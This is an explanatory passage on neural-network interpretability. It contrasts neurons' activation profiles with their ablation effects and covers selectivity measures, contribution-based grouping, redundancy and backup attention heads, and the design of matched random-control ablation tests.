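A neuron's effect on the rest of the network depends on its outgoing weights, which don't affect its own activation and so aren't reflected in its response profile. Neuroscientists use the term "projective field", the counterpart of "receptive field", for the later neurons and outputs that a neuron influences.

Suppose neurons A and B both fire for dogs and always have the same activation $a$. The weight from A to the network's "dog" score is 1, and the weight from B is −1. A response map puts them at the same point, but A raises the dog score by $a$ and B lowers it by $a$. Switching off A makes the answer "dog" less likely, switching off B makes it more likely, and switching off both changes nothing.

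*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general construction. Suppose a neuron with activation $a$ and an outgoing weight of 2 is replaced with two copies, which have identical profiles. If their outgoing weights are 51 and −49, the network computes exactly what it did before, but removing the first copy changes the combined effect from $2a$ to $-49a$. If the weights are 2 and 0 instead, removing the second copy has no effect.

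Neurons far apart on the map can also do the same work, just as features with the same direction have the same effect even if they never fire together.

### One map, three colourings

Ablation can show whether such mismatches occur in trained networks. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) compared responses and ablation effects on the same neuron maps. They trained three copies of a small classifier, one each on handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters and pictures of clothes, with accuracies of 99.0, 95.3 and 91.2 percent respectively. The classifier had three convolutional layers of 64 channels, two fully connected layers of 512 neurons and ten outputs. For each copy, they recorded the responses of 17,280 units to 9,984 test images and used UMAP to place the units of all layers on a joint map.

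They coloured each map in three ways. The first colouring shows each unit's activation on a single example image. The second shows its activational selectivity,

$$AS = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{else}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{else}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's highest average activation for any class and $\mu_{\text{else}}$ is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for trousers and 1 for other clothes scores 0.5, and one that fires only for trousers scores 1. The third colouring shows ablation effect selectivity,

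$$AES = \frac{\Delta_{\max}-\Delta_{\text{else}}}{\Delta_{\max}+\Delta_{\text{else}}},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in any class's accuracy when the unit is off and $\Delta_{\text{else}}$ is the average change for the other classes.

The colourings did not agree. In the clothes network, the units most selective for trousers formed different clusters from the units most active on a picture of trousers, and the ablation effects formed a third pattern. Almost three times as many units had their most selective ablation effect on trousers as on pullovers. Removing any of the trouser units lowered accuracy on trousers, while removing a few of the pullover units raised accuracy on pullovers. The maps of the other two networks were similarly inconsistent. Meyes and colleagues concluded that no single measure captures a unit's role.

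That conclusion is plausible, but some of the disagreement comes from the method. Meyes and colleagues ablated whole convolutional filters, which silences a channel at every position, so all the points of a channel (196 in the first layer) share one ablation colour. Each point has its own activation and selectivity, but the convolutional layers, which supply 94 percent of the points on the map, have only 192 ablation results. The colourings would therefore look different even if selectivity and importance were closely related across channels.

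The ablation score also doesn't measure the size of the effect. With about 1,000 test images per class, a unit whose removal causes one extra mistake in one class scores 1, the same as a unit whose removal ruins accuracy on that class. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 2 points and raises it on the others by an average of 1.9, the score is 39.

The researchers compared the colourings by eye. They used numerical tests for a different question, whether classes that are easy to separate have more units devoted to them. For the clothes network, ease of separation had a correlation of 0.68 with the number of units whose ablation most affected the class (p = 0.03). The correlations for the digits (−0.31) and the characters (0.50) were not significant. The researchers point out that each correlation is based on only ten classes. The paper reports nine tests of this general kind.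 If the tests were independent and none of the relationships existed, at least one test would still reach p = 0.03 about a quarter of the time.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

The selectivity formula comes from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), which had already found that selectivity predicts a unit's importance badly. The researchers switched off units one at a time and measured the damage to performance on test images. In a digit classifier, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, selective channels again mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks through their most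 selective neurons might be misleading.

A few months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result for overall accuracy but found that removing one unit can do much more damage to particular classes. One channel in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Across the layer, a unit's selectivity predicted quite well how much its removal damaged the worst-affected class. Because the worst of 365 classes will always look bad, partly by chance, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of the units, which did less damage to their worst-affected classes.

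Networks can also learn to work without selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a penalty on selectivity during training. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and nearly to zero with an accuracy loss of about 2 percent. However, a network trained without the penalty may still use the selective neurons it has.

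How much a network relies on class-selective channels also depends on their depth and the stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed more and more channels from ResNet50, either in order of selectivity or at random. Random removal did more damage in the first three of the network's four main modules, and removing selective channels did more in the last. In the earlier modules, selective channels mattered more in the first few passes through the training data than later. Suppressing selectivity from the start of training hurt the network, but suppressing it from the fifth pass on made little difference. The researchers suggest that selective channels in early layers are left over from a crude first solution.

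The most careful recent confirmation comes from *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026), which studied a model that reconstructs hidden parts of a radar scene. Singh and Krishna found 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, the grainy noise in radar images. They then gave the model a noisy image but reset these neurons to their activations for the clean one. This should have improved the reconstruction if the neurons were responsible for the damage, but it made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5 percent. Resetting 64 other neurons, all in the first fully connected layer, recovered 44.1 percent of the lost quality on new scenes. Those 64 had been chosen for their estimated effect on the reconstruction, so their success is less surprising than the failure of the speckle neurons. In deeper layers, with equal numbers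 of neurons in each group, recovery was 18.8 percent for neurons chosen by estimated effect and −3.1 percent for neurons chosen by their response to speckle.

There are exceptions. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that fills digits into a puzzle grid. Some of its neurons fire when only one digit fits a particular cell. On boards with two such cells, ablating the neurons for one cell lowered the score of that cell's correct digit by 11.4 and barely affected the other cell. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that switching off 26 neurons of an audio model that respond to classical music and jazz hurt classification more than switching off 26 random neurons. As with the bed channel, the importance of these neurons is clear when researchers measure the particular output their responses suggest.

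### Grouping channels by what they contribute

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) group neurons by their effect on the output rather than by their activations. Their method, CODEC, starts by estimating how much each neuron raised or lowered a chosen output $y$, usually the score of the class the network ranks highest. The simplest estimate is the neuron's activation $h_j$ times the gradient $\partial y/\partial h_j$, which is $a$ for neuron A and $-a$ for neuron B.

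A gradient at one point can be misleading, so the standard version changes a baseline input gradually into the real image and adds up the neuron's effect along the way:

$$c_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. Melander and colleagues approximate the integral with ten steps. In a layer that carries all the information forward, the contributions add up to the total change in the score.

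They calculated each channel's contribution in ResNet50 for 50,000 photographs, summing over the positions in the channel. This gave a table with one row per image and one column per channel, the same shape as a response matrix. A sparse autoencoder approximates each row as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called modes. Each mode is a list of channel weights, so one channel can belong to several modes. For comparison, they trained the same kind of autoencoder on activations.

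On a typical image, fewer channels contributed substantially to the score than were substantially active. A very active channel could also lower the score. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the score at some positions tended to strongly lower it at others. This tendency weakened in deeper layers.

The contribution modes matched image classes better than the activation modes did, especially in the middle layers. The autoencoder had no access to the class labels, but the comparison still gives contributions an advantage. They measure effects on the score of the predicted class, so the table already contains information about which class that is.

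Ablation gives a better test. For each of 1,000 classes, Melander and colleagues found the mode that matched it best and removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode. Removing 2 percent of the channels greatly reduced the network's ability to recognise black widow spiders and left other classes largely intact. Across all classes, it took fewer removals to wipe out recognition of the target class when the channels were chosen from contribution modes than when they were chosen from activation modes. When only the chosen channels were kept, those from contribution modes also preserved recognition of the target class better. Some advantage was expected because a contribution is an estimate of a channel's effect, but the result shows that the estimate works and that grouping channels by activation picks out less effective sets.

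The two kinds of group differed more sharply in ViT-B, a vision transformer. In the deeper half of the model, removing the units associated with a class by activation modes hurt performance on other classes more than on that class. Melander and colleagues suggest that these units represent the class but work against it, as neuron B does. The evidence is weaker than for ResNet50, because each trial used ten classes and ten images per class.

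They also applied CODEC to convolutional models of the retina. Different modes drove the same ganglion cell at different moments, and the light pattern the cell was sensitive to changed with the combination of active modes.

The published modes use only positive contributions, so they leave out neurons that mainly suppress an answer. For a language model with 5.4 billion weights, the researchers measured only how long the contributions take to compute.

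Any of the projection methods could turn a contribution table into a neuron map. The map would separate A from B only if its distance measure kept the sign of the correlation, because $1-\lvert r\rvert$ would place them at the same point again.

### How redundancy hides a role

Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 for dogs, and the network answers "dog" whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either one leaves a sum of 1, so the answer stays the same, but removing both lowers the sum to 0 and changes the answer. Ablating one neuron at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though the network needs at least one of them to answer "dog".

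Neurons with similar profiles are the most likely to compensate for each other in this way, so removing one unit at a time, as in the ablation colouring of Meyes and colleagues, can make a tight cluster look useless. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that, in a language model, ablating a single unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words barely changed the predictions (by less than 0.001 nats). The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends removing the feature's direction from all the units at once.

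Replacements can also come from elsewhere in the network. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied attention heads in GPT-2 that complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads are mainly responsible for producing "Mary". Removing all three lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Gong and colleagues prove that scores measuring one component at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The proof covers activations, gradients and single ablations, and therefore contributions. They instead measure each head's importance before and after removing the main heads, and look for heads whose importance grows.

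Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such backups are dormant. In four language models that judge statements true or false, one or two neurons carry just over half of the effect on the verdict. When they weakened these neurons' signal step by step, the contributions of 68 out of 81 later components changed roughly linearly. Most of the 68 were counterweights, which work against the main neurons. Removing the main neurons' signal also removes what the counterweights respond to, so they oppose less and appear to help. Seven heads in the GPT-2 circuit behaved the same way. On this account, a researcher could detect the compensating components without removing anything first.

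Redundancy also makes it hard to say which neurons do a job. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as one whose first step has the answer Simba and whose final answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and gave them their activations from the first step, which often changed the final answer to the first step's answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

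### A fair test

To test a region of a neuron map, a researcher can remove all its neurons together and compare the damage with that from random groups. The comparison is fair only if the groups are alike in other ways:

1. Use half of the images to find the groups and the other half to measure the damage.
2. Draw each random group from the same layer, with the same number of neurons and a similar level of activity. One way is to sort the layer into ten bands by average activation and take as many neurons from each band as the real group has. In a convolutional layer, count whole channels.
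3. Replace the activations with values from other inputs as well as with zeros.
4. Record the effect on each class, because overall accuracy would have missed the bed channel.
5. Use many random groups. With 19, even a real group that does more damage than all of them reaches only p = 0.05.

Controls need to be matched for activity because removing very active neurons changes the next layer more, whatever they respond to. Singh and Krishna matched their controls by the size of that change. On clean images, replacing the activations of their 64 neurons with average values lowered reconstruction quality by 0.042, compared with at most 0.002 for six matched control groups.

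Yavuz shows that the effect of replacing neurons' activations can depend on the replacement values. In a small language model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But giving the same 12 neurons their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so the model needed a nearly constant signal from them rather than information about a particular city. For a group that responds to dogs, the replacement values should come from images without dogs, since values from other dog images might change nothing.

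Passing this test would show that a group matters, but its members could still do different jobs. A researcher can check this by listing each neuron's contribution to every class score over many images. If the lists correlate more strongly within groups than within the matched random groups, neurons that respond alike also have similar effects on the class scores. A and B would fail this second test because their lists have a correlation of −1.

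The nearest existing experiment is in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021). They grouped neurons in five types of image classifier by the correlations between their activations, then compared the damage from removing each group with the damage from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. For an unusually large number of groups, removal did more damage than removing nearly any of the random groups. On average, though, removing a group did clearly more damage than removing a random one only in VGG16 trained on ImageNet, where it did very roughly 13 to 30 percent more, depending on how the researchers formed the groups.

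In most of the networks where Hod and colleagues tried it, one synthetic image could activate a whole group more strongly than it could a random group. But removing a group spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing a random group did. Hod and colleagues did not match the groups for activity, and they squared the correlations, so neurons that move in opposite directions could end up in the same group. Either choice could obscure a real link between responding alike and doing the same work.
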